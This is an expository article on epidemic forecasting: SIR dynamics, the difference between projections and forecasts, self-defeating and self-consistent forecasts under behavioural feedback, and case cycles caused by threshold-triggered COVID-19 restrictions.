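# Self-defeating epidemic forecasts and restrictions that follow case counts

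## Epidemic growth and the difference between a forecast and a projection

An epidemic forecast is a prediction of how many people will catch a disease, enter hospital or die of it over the coming weeks or months. Epidemiologists make these forecasts for the same people whose behaviour determines how far the disease spreads. Governments restrict contact and individuals become more careful when an outbreak looks severe, and both relax when it wanes. A calculation that assumes fixed behaviour will then be wrong, sometimes partly because it was published.

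In *Epidemic Forecast Follies*, Krapivsky and Redner (2023) recall that the earliest estimates of the American death toll from COVID-19 ranged from tens of thousands to many millions. The reported toll in September 2023 was 1.175 million. They attribute much of the difficulty of forecasting to the competition between the disease and the social response to it, and they think the resulting uncertainty is intrinsic to epidemics.

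### How an epidemic grows and why it ends

Epidemic growth depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people one infected person infects under current conditions. Its starting value is R0. Cases grow when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. Because R is measured per round of infections, the speed of growth or decline also depends on the period, the time from one round to the next, which Krapivsky and Redner call an incubation period.

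At R = 2.5, the starting value in the simulations, one case leads on average to 2.5 new cases in the first period, 6.25 in the second and about 9,500 in the tenth. At R = 2, the tenth period brings 1,024. Cutting R by a fifth removes almost nine-tenths of the infections in the tenth period because the cut applies again at every step. When R is below 1, the same multiplication shrinks the epidemic. At R = 0.8, a thousand cases become 800, then 640, and about 107 after ten periods. This exponential growth and decay turns a modest error about R, or a modest change in how people behave, into a very large error in case counts.

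These figures are averages. An outbreak that starts with one infected person can die out by chance even when R0 is well above 1. In the random version of the standard epidemic model, Krapivsky and Redner put the probability of extinction at 1/R0, or 40 percent for R0 = 2.5. Once many people are infected, chance events average out and growth becomes nearly deterministic.

It cannot go on for ever, since the infected run short of people to infect. Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, asked whether an epidemic stops only when no susceptible people remain, and showed that it need not. Their work is the origin of the SIR model, which sorts a population of constant size N into susceptible people (S), infectious people (I) and recovered people, written R(t) here to keep them apart from the reproduction number. Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious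 Disease Modeling*, give the three equations:

$$\frac{dS(t)}{dt} = -\beta\,\frac{S(t)I(t)}{N}$$

$$\frac{dI(t)}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S(t)I(t)}{N} - \gamma I(t)$$

$$\frac{dR(t)}{dt} = \gamma I(t)$$

Susceptible people catch the disease at a rate that depends on how many people are infectious. The parameter β combines how often people meet with how likely a meeting is to pass on the infection. Infectious people recover at the rate γ, and R0 is the ratio β/γ. A common variant, SEIR, adds an exposed stage for people who have caught the disease but cannot yet transmit it.

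The middle equation can also take the form

$$\frac{dI(t)}{dt} = \left(R_0\,\frac{S(t)}{N} - 1\right)\gamma I(t),$$

and here the reason an epidemic ends without any intervention is easy to see. As people recover and become immune, S/N falls, and more of an infectious person's contacts are with people who can no longer catch the disease. Infections peak when S/N has fallen to 1/R0. For R0 = 2.5, that happens when 40 percent of the population is still susceptible and 60 percent has caught the disease.

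The epidemic continues past its peak, because a great many people are infectious at that moment and go on infecting others, though each now infects fewer than one on average. The fraction c of the population that catches the disease in the end satisfies

$$c + e^{-cR_0} = 1,$$

which for R0 = 2.5 gives c ≈ 0.89. So about 29 percent of the population catches the disease after the peak, close to the maximum of 29.8 percent that *Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model* derives for any value of R0. The remaining 11 percent never catch it.

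Kermack and McKendrick also noticed how sensitive the size of an epidemic is near the threshold. Raising R0 from 1.1 to 1.2 lifts the share of the population eventually infected from 18 to 31 percent, while raising it from 2.5 to 2.6 adds only about one percentage point.

All these results hold β constant. In the equations, R falls below 1 only because susceptible people become scarce. In a real epidemic, R can also fall because people meet less often or because a government closes the places where they would have met. The figure of 89 percent is therefore correct for a population that goes on mixing as usual while most of its members catch the disease, but almost certainly wrong as a prediction for any particular country. Epidemiologists call a statement about what would happen under such an assumption a projection, and a statement about what will happen a forecast.

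### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

The British government's modelling group during COVID-19 was SPI-M-O, the operational subgroup of the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling. It reported to SAGE, the committee that gives ministers scientific advice in emergencies. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* (Nunes, Thommes and colleagues, 2024) describes how Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London explained the group's vocabulary at a 2023 workshop in Lyon. A forecast is a probability distribution over future outcomes, so it has to account for what people and governments will do. A projection extrapolates the present situation, assuming that conditions stay the same. A scenario extrapolates under a stated change in conditions, such as a "reasonable worst case" in which few people comply with restrictions or accept a vaccine. A nowcast estimates the present state of the epidemic,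 since limited testing leaves even that uncertain.

Projections and scenarios are conditional, unlike forecasts. Both kinds can include probabilities, but *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* points out that the probabilities in a scenario apply only if its conditions hold, and that modellers do not usually estimate how likely those conditions are. A 90 percent range around a projected curve therefore does not mean that the real outcome has a 90 percent chance of falling inside it.

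A chart from SPI-M-O (2020) shows the difference. Its first curve extended the trend that English hospital admissions had followed up to 26 October 2020. The other two showed admissions if stringent measures from 2 November or 9 November reduced R to 0.6, the most optimistic value the group thought plausible. At most one of the curves could match what happened, but all three could correctly show what would follow from their assumptions.

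Someone still has to decide what "conditions stay as they are" means. The government's *Introduction to epidemiological modelling, October 2021* (2021) explains that the group's projections left out any future change in policy or behaviour but included the planned vaccine rollout. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* (Manley, Bayley and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers asked modelling teams to assume that only population immunity would change, but to allow for known events such as school terms.

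SPI-M-O had two reasons for not issuing forecasts in the full sense. Future outcomes depend on behaviour, policy and the biology of the virus, which lay outside its remit. A forecast can also change behaviour or policy, which then makes the forecast wrong. A later government document, *Epidemiological Modelling Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), gives another reason, which is that true forecasts, such as those for the weather, look only a few days ahead because the uncertainty beyond that is too great. This reason is weaker, because a very uncertain forecast should have a wide range but is still unconditional.

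SPI-M-O's *Medium-term projections and model descriptions* (2020) notes that a change in policy or behaviour takes one to two weeks to affect hospital admissions and three to four weeks to affect deaths. Most of the people who will die in the next fortnight have already caught the virus, so a projection of deaths over that period is close to a forecast. After that, the two diverge if people change their behaviour, though the gap can stay small if they change it little. Manley and colleagues scored English projections from November 2021 to December 2022 as though they were forecasts. They thought the difference was minimal because England had almost no legal restrictions in that period.

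On 21 September 2020, *Chief Scientific Advisor and Chief Medical Officer briefing on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (Vallance and Whitty, 2020) showed the British public a graph of how daily cases would grow if they kept doubling. Patrick Vallance, the Chief Scientific Adviser, estimated that cases were doubling roughly every seven days. At that rate, 5,000 cases a day would become 10,000 after one week, 20,000 after two and 40,000 after three, reaching about 50,000 by the middle of October. Vallance said twice that the graph was not a prediction, and that the challenge was to make sure the doubling time did not stay at seven days.

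*Tracking UK Covid-19 cases* (Oke, Howdon and Heneghan, 2020) compared the curve with the reported counts and found that the 49,000 cases projected for 13 October had not occurred. The curve was therefore false as a forecast, but it was sound as a conditional projection, because if cases double every week for four weeks, they multiply by sixteen, whether or not that doubling actually happens.

The curve's starting trend was also open to criticism. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found that weekly doubling was at the faster end of the available estimates. SAGE's latest estimate was growth of 2 to 7 percent a day, and even at 7 percent the count on 13 October would have been about 21,600. Full Fact also doubted that the country was running enough tests to confirm 49,000 cases in a day. Public caution and new restrictions therefore cannot explain the whole shortfall, since some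 of it may have come from overestimated growth and some from limited testing.

### Reacting to the forecast and reacting to the epidemic

A self-defeating forecast is one whose publication causes actions that make it false. In *Why do people assume all models are forecasts?*, Kucharski, who contributed to about forty reports for SPI-M-O, observes that carrying an umbrella because of a weather forecast does not change the chance of rain, whereas public and government action does change an epidemic. He compares a scenario to the odds a poker player calculates before deciding whether to call a bet. If the player folds because the odds are bad, avoiding a loss does not show that the odds were wrong.

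Reassuring forecasts can fail in the same way as alarming ones, which are the usual example. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, describe how a forecast of a high peak prompts measures that lower the peak, and the milder outlook then prompts an easing of those measures that can raise it again.

People respond both to predictions and to the epidemic itself, which creates two feedback loops that are easy to confuse. In the first, they react to a published forecast or projection, as the British government did in March 2020 after Imperial College's Report 9, which Lucie White calls pivotal in steering the country's response. In the second, they react to case counts, deaths, full hospitals or a colleague who falls ill. The second loop would operate even if no forecast or projection were published.

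Both loops make a fixed-behaviour projection wrong, but only the first makes a forecast self-defeating in the strict sense. In the second loop, the unpublished forecast is wrong because the forecaster left out the public's reaction to rising cases. A forecaster who had predicted that reaction could have been right, but it is hard to predict. Thorsten Lehr of Saarland University, whose remarks Nunes and colleagues also report, concluded that long-term forecasting is impossible without a way to predict the behaviour of the population and of politicians.

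Record and Pershing put each loop into the SIR model separately. They let the contact rate (the β of the equations above) move towards a target that falls as the perceived threat grows:

$$K = 1 - 0.8x^2$$

In the loop that runs through the epidemic, x is the share of the population currently infected. In the loop that runs through the forecast, x is the peak share that the ordinary SIR formula predicts from the current contact rate. The removal rate is 0.1 and the contact rate starts at 1, so R0 is 10. With no response, the formula predicts a peak with 67 percent of the population infected at once.

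The peak is about 8 percent lower, at roughly 62 percent of the population, when people adjust quickly to current infections, and about 12 percent lower, at roughly 59 percent, when they adjust quickly to the forecast. The forecast has more effect because it is alarming from the first day, when only one person in a thousand is infected and current infections are too few to give people much reason to change. People who follow the forecast can also take about ten time units to adjust and still get most of the benefit, while people who respond to current infections barely lower the peak if they take any longer than that.

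In the forecast loop, the opening forecast of 67 percent is self-defeating because people who read it cut their contacts, which makes it wrong. Later forecasts, calculated with the same formula, fall along with the contact rate until they settle near 59 percent. This last forecast is self-consistent, meaning that it stays correct after people have reacted to it. In the other loop, where restrictions follow case counts, 67 percent is just as wrong, even though nobody has read it.

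The sizes of these effects mean little outside the model. An R0 of 10 is four times the value in Krapivsky and Redner's simulations, and Record and Pershing chose the shape of the response for its simplicity. In real epidemics, both feedback loops also operate at once. Forecasters work from the same case counts that worry the public, and in September 2020 Vallance showed rising hospital admissions in Spain and France minutes before he showed the doubling curve. If people see fewer friends after a briefing like that, we cannot separate the effect of the curve from that of the admissions using case data alone.

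## Whether a published forecast can survive the reaction to it

At least some forecasts can stay correct after people have read them. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public prediction can make itself false (cited in Perdomo 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). His argument seems to lead to an infinite regress, in which the forecaster revises the forecast to allow for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the revised forecast, and that forecast is wrong too. But in Record and Pershing's epidemic model, the forecasts settled on a number that stayed correct.

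### A forecast that comes true

Suppose that an epidemic would peak at 100 (thousand cases a day) if nobody reacted to any forecast. A health ministry publishes a figure f for the peak, and the higher the figure, the more careful people become. The peak that follows is then a function of the published figure, for instance

$$F(f) = \frac{100}{1 + f/50}.$$

If the ministry publishes 100, people cut their contacts sharply and the peak is only 33. If it publishes 20, they worry less and the peak is 71. If it publishes 50, the peak is 50. The figure of 50 is a self-consistent forecast, a solution of the equation

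$$F(f) = f.$$

The ministry could also have been right by forecasting 100 and not publishing it. Publishing the forecast of 50 halved the peak. But as Perdomo points out, an outsider who sees only accurate forecasts and their outcomes may conclude that the forecasts had no influence.

A solution exists under quite general conditions. The peak need only lie between 0 and 100, and a small change in the published figure must never make the peak jump. If the ministry publishes 0, the peak cannot be lower than the figure, and if it publishes 100, the peak cannot be higher. As the published figure rises from 0 to 100, the peak therefore goes from at or above the figure to at or below it, and without a jump the two must be equal at some point. On a graph, this is where the curve F(f) meets the diagonal, on which outcome and forecast are equal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology,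 extends the argument to forecasts made up of several numbers, such as the height of the peak, its date and the number of deaths.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, used Brouwer's theorem to argue that social scientists can predict publicly and correctly. In their model of the market for a typical commodity, the price depends on the price suppliers expect, which depends on the published prediction. Herbert Simon gave a similar proof in the same year for elections, where a published poll can change how people vote. According to Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, both proofs rely on the variables being bounded and the functions that connect them being continuous. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is private prediction, meaning a prediction that the forecaster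 does not announce.

Public forecasting is harder than that conclusion suggests, because a forecaster has to know F to publish the right number. Palacio-Vera objects that this requires knowing every equation in the model, including how much people will believe the prediction, so forecasters may never find the correct figure even if it exists. Suppose people take the ministry's figures half as seriously as it thinks, so that the true reaction is 100/(1 + f/100). If the ministry publishes 50, the peak will be 67, while the self-consistent figure is 62.

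*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) models exchange under uncertainty. In this model, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved.

### Learning from the last error

A forecaster who does not know F might still find the solution by trial and error. Suppose the same epidemic returns every winter, and each year the ministry publishes the previous year's peak as its forecast. Starting from 100, the published figures are 100, 33, 60, 45, 52 and 49, and they keep getting closer to 50.

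They converge because of the slope of F at the solution. The slope is

$$F'(f) = -\frac{2}{(1 + f/50)^2},$$

which is −0.5 at f = 50. A figure that is 1 too high therefore leads to a peak that is about 0.5 too low, and each error is about half the size of the one before. If the slope were steeper than −1, each error would be larger than the last.

People can react much more strongly without making the slope that steep. If the reaction is 100/(1 + f/5), the self-consistent peak falls to 20 and the slope there is −0.8, so the figures converge more slowly but still converge. The trouble comes when people ignore low figures and then react sharply within a narrow range, as in

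$$F(f) = \frac{100}{1 + (f/50)^3}.$$

Publishing 50 still leads to a peak of 50, but the slope there is −1.5. A ministry that starts with 51 will publish 48.5, 52.3, 46.7 and 55.1 in the following years. Eventually its figures alternate between about 11 and 99, giving a false alarm one year and false reassurance the next.

A correct forecast can therefore exist even if repeated correction does not find it. Grunberg and Modigliani insisted on this in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), a reply to Roger Buck. Buck had argued that correct public prediction is possible provided that successive adjusted predictions converge, so that the forecaster eventually catches up with the public. They called this a tempting mistake about their theorem. A forecaster who knows F can publish 50 in the first year, however steep the reaction. Without knowing F, a forecaster can make smaller corrections. If the ministry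 publishes the midpoint between last year's forecast and last year's peak, its forecasts under the steep reaction are 100, 56, 49 and 50.

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name performative prediction. In *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the standard example is a bank that estimates borrowers' risk of default and charges risky borrowers more interest. The higher rate makes them more likely to default. When a model goes wrong in this way, a common remedy is to retrain it on the newest data, just as the ministry publishes last year's peak.

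Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the settings of a model, D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes after people have acted on that model, and ℓ for the measure of error. A model is performatively stable if

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A performatively stable model fits the outcomes it produces at least as well as any other settings would, so retraining it on those outcomes changes nothing. When the model is a single published number f and ℓ is the squared error, the best-fitting number is the average outcome, so a performatively stable forecast is a solution of F(f) = f.

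Their main theorem gives a condition under which retraining converges:

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here ε is the most that the distribution of outcomes can shift for each unit of change in the model, while β and γ describe the smoothness and curvature of the error measure. For the squared error β and γ are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1, which means that a change in the published figure must always move the outcome by less than the change itself. The first example satisfies this for all figures from 33 to 100, where the slope is never steeper than −0.72. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle, as happens with the steep reaction.

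A real epidemic does not return every winter in the same form, so forecasters get few chances to correct themselves. Palacio-Vera offers a more hopeful result, but it also relies on repetition. His model includes people he calls hermits, who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as going out because everyone else seems to be staying at home. If a correct private prediction is possible, hermits are numerous, and people revise their expectations after each error, then a correct public prediction is also possible, even if the forecaster does not know how many people believe it. During a single wave of infection, however, people may not have time to learn from several errors before the peak.

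### A gradual reaction in an epidemic model

Record and Pershing's simulation derives a reaction function from the SIR model. Record and Pershing add a fourth equation for the contact rate, which they write as α:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = r\alpha\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{K}\right).$$

Here K is the target, 1 − 0.8x², and r sets how quickly people move towards it. The paper compares countries' infection levels with an index of government restrictions to support a target that falls as infections rise.

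The forecast comes from the standard formula for the peak of an SIR epidemic. With a removal rate of 0.1, the predicted share of the population infected at the peak is

$$I_* = 1 - \frac{0.1}{\alpha}\left(1 + \ln\frac{\alpha}{0.1}\right).$$

The target and the formula together serve as F. A published peak x leads people to the contact rate K(x), which leads to a new peak. If people adjusted fully before the infection spread, a forecast of 67 percent would lead to a peak of 55 percent, a forecast of 55 to a peak of 60, and a forecast of 60 to a peak of 58. The slope of F near the solution is only about −0.36, so the figures converge quickly to 59 percent, which the simulation also reaches. The simulated figures do not oscillate on the way, because the forecast changes continuously while people adjust gradually.

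When r is very small, following the forecast has no advantage over following current infections, because the epidemic peaks before people have changed their behaviour and neither kind of information helps.

Record and Pershing also tested inaccurate forecasts by multiplying the predicted peak by factors from 0.4 to 1.6. If people respond quickly, an overestimate leads to a lower real peak than an accurate forecast would, and an underestimate leads to a higher one. If people adjust at once, the model's equations give a real peak of about 49 percent with a factor of 1.6 and about 66 percent with a factor of 0.4. The published forecasts would be about 78 and 26 percent, so both would still be wrong after the public reacted. If people respond slowly, an overestimate also gives them more time to react, while an underestimate gives them less.

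In this model, a higher forecast can only help, because restrictions do no harm and people never lose trust after a false alarm. Record and Pershing acknowledge that trust may grow or decline over a series of forecasts, and that the asymmetry between high and low forecasts raises an ethical question about exaggeration.

They could calculate F because they had specified the reaction themselves. In a real epidemic, forecasters have to estimate the reaction. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) explains that case counts often contain too little information to determine how people respond, particularly early in an outbreak. Different descriptions of behaviour can fit the same data about equally well and still imply different paths for R, so two forecasters whose models both fit the past could publish different self-consistent forecasts.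 The paper cites a 2024 review of COVID-19 models with endogenous behaviour, in which 68 percent of the studies fitted their models to observed data but only 25 percent compared forecasts with what happened. In the 2026 model, people respond to the state of the epidemic, so even a good fit would not show how they respond to a published forecast.

### Restrictions that start at a published number

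The proofs from 1954 fail if the reaction jumps. Suppose that the government imposes restrictions whenever the ministry publishes a peak of 60 or more, and that the restrictions cut the peak to 20. Below 60 it does nothing and the peak is 100:

$$F(f) = \begin{cases} 100 & \text{if } f < 60 \\ 20 & \text{if } f \ge 60. \end{cases}$$

No published forecast can be correct here, because any figure below 60 leads to a peak of 100 and any figure of 60 or more leads to a peak of 20. On the graph, the line for F jumps over the diagonal without touching it. If a ministry publishes last year's peak as its forecast each year, its forecasts will alternate between 100 and 20 forever. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example where the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Repeated retraining then makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0. The most accurate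 prediction is one half, which is the threshold. In the epidemic example, the most accurate forecast is 60, which is wrong by 40.

An on-off rule creates this contradiction only when the restrictions are effective enough to bring the peak below the level that triggers them, as a government would normally want. If the restrictions were weaker and cut the peak only to 70, the ministry could publish 70 and be right. A government that acts on measured hospital admissions instead of a forecast avoids the contradiction, though its restrictions may switch on and off repeatedly.

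The physicist John Barrow thought that jumps undermined Simon's proof altogether. In *In short*, a letter to a newspaper about a review of one of his books, Barrow (1998) argued that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete systems such as choices. For a large population, the objection matters little in practice. Each person either stays at home or goes out, but if people have different thresholds, a slightly higher forecast changes the behaviour of only a few of them. F then changes in very small steps, so some published number will be almost exactly right. But a national lockdown is a single decision that affects everyone, so its step can be as large as the one from 100 to 20.

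Perdomo shows that a forecaster can still achieve a weak kind of accuracy by choosing the forecast at random. Suppose the ministry faces many such epidemics and tosses a coin each time, publishing 60 for heads and 59.9 for tails. Half of the peaks will be 20 and half will be 100. The average peak is 60 and the average forecast is 59.95, so the forecasts are almost exactly right on average, even though each is wrong by about 40. Checking the forecasts of 60 and 59.9 separately would reveal these errors.

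Perdomo's general theorem covers any reaction, however abrupt, provided that the outcomes stay within fixed limits. A forecaster can learn a randomised rule of this kind by publishing forecasts and observing what follows, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds, which rules the method out for pandemics. Perdomo also warns that such forecasts can be useless. In his example, the randomised forecast stays close to 50 percent and has an average squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible in that setting, while a forecast of 0 would have an error of 0.01.

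### Whether probabilities help

The contradiction can remain even if the ministry publishes a probability to reflect its uncertainty about whether the government will act. Let q be the published probability that the peak will be 100 rather than 20. The expected peak is then 20 + 80q, which reaches 60 when q is one half. If the government restricts contact whenever the expected peak is 60 or more, publishing a q of one half or above guarantees a peak of 20, so the true probability of the high peak is zero. Publishing a lower q guarantees a peak of 100, so the true probability is one. Every probability forecast is therefore wrong, just as every single-number forecast was. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an almost identical example about COVID-19, in which a government introduces social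 distancing when the forecast probability of many cases exceeds one half.

A correct probability exists again if the chance of restrictions rises gradually with the published probability of the high peak. Suppose that publishing a probability q gives a probability q of restrictions, so that a forecast of 30 percent gives a 30 percent chance. The true probability of the high peak is then 1 − q, and a forecast of 50 percent is correct. The 1954 proof applies here to the probability of restrictions, which has to change smoothly even though the restrictions themselves are all or nothing.

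This solution can be fragile. Suppose the government never acts below 40 percent, always acts above 60 percent, and becomes steadily more likely to act in between. A forecast of 50 percent is again correct. But if the ministry publishes 52 percent, the chance of restrictions rises to 60 percent and the true probability of the high peak falls to 40 percent. If the ministry published 40 percent next time, the government would not act and the high peak would be certain. The closer the government's reaction comes to a sharp cut-off, the more precisely the ministry has to know that reaction.

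A ministry may be unsure where a sharp cut-off lies. If it thinks the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60 percent, then 50 percent is the right forecast given what it knows. But the government knows its own cut-off, so it can tell for certain in advance whether the high peak will happen.

Boeken and colleagues propose making the forecast conditional on the policy. In the example, the ministry would publish a peak of 100 without restrictions and 20 with them. Both statements stay correct whatever the government decides after reading them. SPI-M-O calls such statements scenarios, so the modellers' habit of avoiding unconditional forecasts has a mathematical justification as well as an institutional one. But the ministry would no longer say which peak to expect. Boeken and colleagues also mention the alternative of forecasting only over periods too short for new measures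 to have much effect.

Even when correct conditional forecasts are available, the usual scoring methods may not reward a forecaster for publishing them, because these methods assume that the forecast does not affect the outcome. When it can, a forecaster may score better by steering events towards an outcome that is easy to predict. Boeken and colleagues prove that the standard scoring rules do not in general favour correct forecasts in this setting.

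Their solution also requires that, once the policy is given, publishing the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome. This condition can easily fail in an epidemic, because people who read that the peak will be 100 without restrictions may stay at home even if the government does nothing. If they react as in the first example, the peak without restrictions will be 33, and the forecast of 100 will be false. To publish a correct figure for that case, the ministry would again have to solve F(f) = f, this time for the public's voluntary reaction alone.

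## How restrictions with on and off thresholds make case counts cycle

A government can tie its restrictions to a measured indicator, such as daily cases or weekly intensive-care admissions, instead of a published forecast. Restrictions start when the indicator reaches an on-threshold and stop when it falls to an off-threshold, which is usually lower. This rule makes cases rise and fall in cycles, so forecasting remains difficult.

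### One cycle from growth to regrowth

Suppose daily cases grow at a rate g without restrictions and decline at a rate d under them. Restrictions start when the reported count reaches H_on and stop when it falls to H_off. Either change takes T days to affect the count, because infected people need time to develop symptoms, get tested and appear in the statistics.

Cases grow from a low level until they reach H_on, and the government imposes restrictions. The count keeps growing at the old rate for another T days and overshoots the threshold. It peaks at

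$$H_{peak} = H_{on}\,e^{gT}.$$

The count then declines. When it reaches H_off, the government lifts the restrictions, but the decline continues for another T days, down to

$$H_{trough} = H_{off}\,e^{-dT},$$

and growth starts again. The whole cycle lasts

$$\left(\frac{1}{g} + \frac{1}{d}\right)\left[\ln\frac{H_{on}}{H_{off}} + (g+d)\,T\right].$$

A cycle ends at the level where it began, so the growth rate times the days of growth must equal the decline rate times the days of decline. Restrictions start T days before the decline and stop T days before it ends, which means that they last exactly as long as the decline does. They are therefore in force for a share

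$$\frac{g}{g+d}$$

of the time, whatever the thresholds and the delay.

If cases grow at a rate of g = 0.10 per day without restrictions and shrink at d = 0.05 per day with them, they double in about 7 days and halve in about 14. With 6.5 days between rounds of infection, R is about 1.9 without restrictions and 0.7 with them. If the thresholds are 100 and 50 cases a day and the delay is 14 days, the count peaks at about 406 and bottoms out at about 25. It rises for 28 days and falls for 56, so each cycle lasts 84 days, and restrictions are in force for two-thirds of that time.

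Most of this swing comes from the delay. Without it, the count would cycle between 50 and 100 every 21 days, and each day of delay adds four and a half days to the cycle. With the delay, the count averages about 136 over a full cycle, higher than the level at which the government imposes restrictions.

These formulas assume that few people become immune during a cycle and that people do not adjust their behaviour on their own as cases rise.

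### Projections made inside a cycle

Suppose a forecaster looks at the data seven days before the peak, when the count is about 200 and has grown steadily for three weeks. The forecaster projects the same growth for another 28 days, which gives a 16-fold rise to about 3,300. Instead, the count grows for 7 days, declines for 21, and ends at about 140, or 0.7 of its level on the day of the forecast. The projection is 23 times too high, even though the restrictions had been in force for a week when the forecaster made it.

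A projection made seven days before the trough fails by the same factor in the other direction. The count is then about 35, and four more weeks of decline would bring it down to 9, but it rises to about 200. If the count turns after τ days, a projection h days ahead is wrong by a factor of

$$e^{(g+d)(h-\tau)}.$$

A one-week projection made on either day would have been correct, and all of the error comes from the three weeks after the turn.

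A forecaster who knows the rule can predict at least the range of the count much better. Suppose the forecaster thinks the delay is 14 days when it is really 17. The count then moves between 21 and 547 instead of the predicted 25 and 406, it averages 162 instead of 136, and restrictions are still in force two-thirds of the time. But the cycle lasts 97 days instead of 84, so the timing error grows with each cycle. The forecaster expects another peak of 406 on day 251, three predicted cycles after a peak. The actual count that day is about 32, and the peak comes 40 days later.

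The band and the average are therefore much easier to predict than the dates. In a real epidemic, the growth rate also changes with new variants, school terms and the weather, so the predicted dates become less accurate over time even if the forecaster starts with the right values.

### Threshold rules in COVID-19 simulations

In Imperial College's Report 9, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) simulated two years of the epidemic in Great Britain, with individual people who met in households, schools, workplaces and the wider community. They tested a rule that switched restrictions on and off according to weekly intensive-care cases, because hospitals were likely to test their sickest patients. In the strictest version, the rule controlled social distancing of the whole population and the closure of schools and universities, while people with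 symptoms isolated and their households quarantined throughout.

With an R0 of 2.2 and on and off thresholds of 100 and 50 cases a week, the measures that switched on and off were in force about two-thirds of the time. The formula for the share of time in force implies that cases grew about twice as fast without these measures as they declined with them. The lag in the paper between a new measure and its effect on hospital cases is two to three weeks, so the 14-day delay in the worked example is at the short end of that range.

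Ferguson and colleagues described such policies as robust to uncertainty in R0. Their main results, for which they set the off-threshold at a quarter of the on-threshold, support this for the strictest package. With an on-threshold of 100 they found:

| R0 | Peak intensive-care beds, no measures | Peak intensive-care beds, threshold rule | Share of time with social distancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 130,000 | 1,300 | 61% |
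| 2.2 | 160,000 | 1,600 | 66% |
| 2.4 | 180,000 | 1,800 | 77% |
| 2.6 | 230,000 | 1,800 | 84% |

Under the rule, the peak differs by only 500 beds between the lowest and the highest R0, but the time that people spend under restrictions is still uncertain. A higher R0 makes cases grow faster and decline more slowly, and both changes raise the share of time under restrictions, g/(g + d). Ministers could have relied on these figures to plan hospital beds, but they would still not have known how long schools and businesses would be disrupted.

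The robustness also depends on restrictions being strong enough to reverse growth. In the version without school and university closures, the peak rises from 3,500 beds at an R0 of 2.0 to 16,000 at 2.6, more than three times Britain's surge capacity of about 5,000. At an R0 of 2.6, the restrictions in this version probably can't bring R below 1 alone, so cases keep growing until enough people are immune.

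In the simulation, as in the simple formulas, the off-threshold affected neither the peak nor the share of time under restrictions. But raising the on-threshold from 100 to 400 at an R0 of 2.4 increased the peak only about 2.7-fold, from 1,800 beds to 4,900, whereas the formula predicts a fourfold rise.

In *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths, and demand*, Davies, Kucharski and colleagues (2020) allowed for a much wider range of R0. They ran their model of the United Kingdom 200 times for each policy, drawing R0 each time from a normal distribution with a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 0.6. A lockdown that cut contacts outside the home by 90 percent started when COVID-19 patients needed more than 1,000 intensive-care beds and ended when they needed fewer. Milder measures stayed in place between lockdowns. Cycles can arise even with a single threshold,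 because the delay alone can separate the peak from the trough.

The median peak was 4,900 beds, with a 95 percent prediction interval from 1,800 to 32,000. The country had 4,562 intensive-care beds before any expansion. In the median run, demand would therefore have peaked above capacity even with a lockdown that began when less than a quarter of those beds were in use. Thompson (2020), in *Epidemiological models are important tools for guiding COVID-19 interventions*, quotes an earlier version of the study, which gave 5,000 beds and an interval from 3,200 to 39,000.

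The interval is far wider than the range in Report 9, partly because the delay amplifies differences in growth. If cases grow at 10 percent a day, they quadruple in 14 days, but at 20 percent a day they multiply by 16. In runs with a very high R0, even a lockdown may not have brought R below 1.

The simple formula does not predict that the threshold affects the time spent in lockdown, but it did. With a trigger of 1,000 beds, the United Kingdom was in lockdown for a median of 69 percent of the period up to the end of 2021. With a trigger of 5,000 beds, the median fell to 33 percent, but the median peak was 12,000 beds. The higher trigger probably led to less time in lockdown because more people became immune. About 25 million people caught the virus under the higher trigger, compared with 11 million under the lower one, which left fewer people to infect when each lockdown ended.

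The worst week could come at almost any point in the simulation. With the 1,000-bed trigger, cases peaked in week 60 in the median run, but the 95 percent interval stretched from week 8 to week 92 of about 100 simulated weeks. An epidemic under such a rule has several peaks, and small differences can determine which is the highest.

Other modellers advised against the approach because of its worst cases. Thom Rawson and colleagues at Oxford University compared a gradual release from lockdown with releasing everyone and locking down again if infections rose too high, and found the worst case of a gradual release more manageable (Medical Xpress, 2020).

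### Lower thresholds and shorter cycles

Davey and Glass (2008), in *Rescinding Community Mitigation Strategies in an Influenza Pandemic*, studied how low cases should fall before a community lifts its restrictions. They simulated influenza in a town of 10,000 people that kept either its children and teenagers or all its residents at home. The restrictions began after ten diagnosed cases, ended once seven days passed with no more than a chosen number of new cases (from zero to three), and resumed after ten further cases.

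With 90 percent compliance, every epidemic recurred when the threshold was three cases, and the town went through an average of 3.2 to 5.8 rounds of restrictions, depending on the scenario. When the threshold was zero, only one epidemic in ten recurred, and the average was below 1.1 rounds.

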